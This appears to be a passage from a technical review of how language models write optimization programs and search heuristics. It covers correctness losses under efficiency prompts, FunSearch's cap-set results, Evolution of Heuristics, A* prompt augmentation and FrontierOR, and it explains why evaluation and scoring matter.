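Some plain Python programs replaced a complete search with an incomplete one. One problem is to fill a square grid so that the sums of its rows, columns and diagonals are consecutive numbers. GPT-5.3-Codex's baseline program tried every arrangement of small grids. Its efficiency version dropped this search and only made random swaps, mostly in lines with unsuitable sums. Correctness fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

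Other programs added too many constraints. For a puzzle about connecting pairs of numbers with paths, GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc description grew from 40 lines to 156. Many of the new lines stated consequences of the rules and were meant to help the solver. On four of the six instances, the expanded problem was too large for CP-SAT to load within the time limit, and correctness fell from 100% to 0%.

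Unproven bounds are harder to notice. The five coins from the first section have a total value of 29 and a total tax of 12. Suppose that a model, asked for tight bounds, reasons that the average tax is 12/29 per unit of value, so a sum of 12 should cost at least 12 × 12/29 ≈ 4.97. Since taxes are whole numbers, it rounds up to 5 and adds one line to the solver description:

```text
tax(s1) + tax(s2) + tax(s3) >= 5
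```

The average is not a lower bound, because the best selection can use coins with below-average taxes. The new line excludes (3, 9), which has a tax of 4. The solver then returns (8, 4), with a tax of 6, and reports it as optimal, which it is for the problem the model wrote. The program passes the smoke and scaling checks, and a verifier that tests the rules and the target also accepts the result. The admissible estimate from the first section, m/4, gives a valid bound of 3, which excludes nothing.

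A wrong bound can also leave no solution. The input for the bus driver problem includes a lower bound on the number of shifts. GPT-5.3-Codex's efficiency version fixed the number of shifts at this bound, as if it were the minimum, and deleted the objective. If the bound is 20 and the true minimum is 21, no schedule meets the constraints. Correctness fell from 75% to 8.3%.

One of the paper's examples of a harmful bound is doubtful. In a printing problem, a program limited the copies of each design to the number ordered plus the total surplus, and correctness fell from 100% to 43%. But if every order must be filled, no design can exceed its order by more than the total surplus, so this limit excludes no valid solution. The program also replaced CP-SAT's built-in minimization with a series of separate searches, which may have caused timeouts.

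The patterns didn't usually do harm, either. Four were common: unproven bounds, incomplete search, extra constraints, and starting the solver from a solution worked out in advance. For each pattern and model, Wang and colleagues calculated the average change in correctness on the problems where the pattern appeared. Ten of the 12 averages were slightly positive, and the two negative ones were for DeepSeek's unproven bounds and incomplete searches. Their examples show how an optimization can go wrong, but finding one of these patterns in a program is weak evidence that the optimization went wrong there.

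The prompt's wording probably contributed to the losses. It discouraged exhaustive search and suggested random restarts, so a model that gave up completeness was partly following instructions. Asking for a faster program that still guarantees an optimal solution might have had a different effect.

Requests for speed worked best when the model used features built into the solver. For example, MiniZinc has a built-in constraint called `circuit`, which requires a route to form a single loop. When GPT-5.3-Codex was asked for speed and used `circuit`, its programs were a median of 5.5 times as fast, with no loss of correctness, although this covers only about five problems.

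Revising the programs didn't reliably remove bad optimizations, because the checks detected only crashes, wrong formats and slow runs. So Wang and colleagues limit their warning to programs that a model writes once and revises a few times. Methods that score the answers and compare many programs have had much more success with model-written heuristics.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced *FunSearch*, which had a model write a very large number of programs and kept the best. One task was to find large *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points, each with n coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid.

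A person first writes a scoring function and the fixed part of the program. For cap sets, the fixed part goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch improves it in a loop:

1. It puts two earlier versions of the function in a prompt, with the better one last.
2. The model writes a new version.
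3. An evaluator runs the program and scores it by the size of its cap set. It discards programs that crash, take too long or return invalid output.
4. FunSearch stores the new version. Versions with higher scores are more likely to appear in later prompts.

FunSearch develops several groups of programs separately so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. It periodically replaces the weaker half of the groups with copies of the best programs from the others.

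A bad priority function can only make the cap set smaller, because the fixed part of the program enforces the rule. R1's planning heuristics were safe in a similar way. But the false coin bound changes which solutions the solver can return.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points with eight coordinates each, larger than any known before. Each result took about a million samples from Codey, a fast coding model from Google. The method also produced better rules for *online bin packing*, in which items arrive one at a time and the program must choose a bin for each before the next arrives. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that in ten runs, FunSearch's rules used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The standard rule of choosing the fullest bin with enough room used 3.90% more than that minimum.

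Finding the cap set of 512 points also took a lot of luck, since only four of the 140 runs reported in the supplement did so. In tests on a related problem, the full method found a complete solution in two of five runs. No run found one when earlier programs were not fed back to the model, or when the fixed part of the program was removed, with five runs of each. These counts are small, but each omission also clearly worsened the average score. A run of two million samples cost an estimated $800 to $1,400 with an open model.

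### Fewer samples with selection

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, needed only about 2,000 model calls for a bin packing rule. Their method stores a short description of each rule's idea along with its code and score. GPT-3.5 received five kinds of request:

- Write a rule that differs as much as possible from several existing ones.
- Find an idea that several rules share and build a new rule on it.
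- Improve one rule.
- Change one rule's numerical settings.
- Remove unnecessary parts from one rule.

The method makes each request 20 times per round, keeps the 20 best rules and repeats this for 20 rounds.

The most useful comparison tests whether selection improves on drawing more samples alone. The best of 10,000 rules that GPT-3.5 wrote independently used 2.44% more bins than the theoretical minimum. The evolved rules used 0.66% more than the minimum, with a fifth as many calls. Storing the ideas also helped, because a version that kept only code used 2.57% more than the minimum. Each figure averages three runs.

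A heuristic that scores well on the instances used to select it can do badly on instances of other sizes. Liu and colleagues selected rules on instances with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 100. In a separate test, a rule from a code-only version of their method used 3.23% more bins than the minimum on new instances of that size, but 149% more on instances with 1,000 items. The full method's rule used between 0.6% and 2.3% more than the minimum on all six combinations of size and capacity. Anyone who plans to use a heuristic on many sizes should therefore include several sizes in the scoring.

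### Showing the model the A* code

*Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A* Search* (Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method to write heuristics for A*. The researchers added the search program to the prompt, including its main loop, goal test and successor function, which showed the model how A* would combine the heuristic's estimate with the path cost so far. All versions used 1,600 prompts per run after an initial round, so extra samples can't explain the differences between them.

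One task was to rearrange goods in a warehouse so that nothing blocks an item needed sooner. The other was a 20 × 20 sliding-tile puzzle, scrambled with 200 random moves. Each heuristic guided A* on ten training instances. An instance solved in m moves scored (m − b)/b, where b was a simple lower bound on the number of moves, and the method tried to minimize the average score. Unsolved instances counted as solutions of 100 or 200 moves, depending on the task.

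On the warehouse task, adding the A* code improved both the best and the median result for all three models tested. Adding a detailed problem description as well gave the best results. On the sliding puzzle, the A* code helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B most, and this small model wrote better heuristics than GPT-4o.

Qwen's best puzzle heuristic solved all ten training instances and seven of ten new ones. With the same limit of ten minutes per instance, a standard admissible heuristic solved five of the training instances and six of the new ones. On the five training instances that both solved, the generated heuristic's average score was 0.281, versus 0.252 for the standard one, so its solutions were slightly longer. The scoring rewarded short solutions but didn't require admissibility. The printed A* code also never reconsiders a state it has already generated, even if it later finds a shorter path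 to it, so it can miss the shortest solution even with an admissible heuristic.

### What scoring adds

The methods differ greatly in how many programs they try and what they test:

| Method | Programs written per run | What decides which program to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' efficiency prompt | At most 5 | Whether it runs, returns the right format and finishes in time |
| FunSearch | About 1 million | The quality of its solutions |
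| Evolution of Heuristics, bin packing | About 2,000 | The average number of bins on five instances |
| A* code in the prompt | About 1,600 | The average number of moves on ten instances |

Even a few scored attempts can help on large problems. *FrontierOR* (2026) contains 180 optimization tasks from research papers, some with tens of millions of variables. A program succeeds on an instance if it returns a feasible solution at most 1% worse than the one found by the Gurobi solver, in no more time than Gurobi took. Speed matters here because Gurobi often reaches its one-hour limit without proving its solution is optimal.

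On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5's programs, written without any scoring, succeeded on 51% of instances. Three methods, including a version of Evolution of Heuristics, then had GPT-5.6-Sol improve these programs. Each method could test 20 candidate programs per task on one large instance, with feedback on solution quality, speed and broken constraints. This raised the success rate to 76–78% on four other instances of each task.

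The programs succeeded on 94% to 98% of the instances used for scoring, so part of their improvement didn't carry over to other instances. On those other instances, performance improved for 21 to 23 tasks and got worse for seven to ten, depending on the method. Keeping the original program and comparing it with the improved one on new instances would catch many of these losses.
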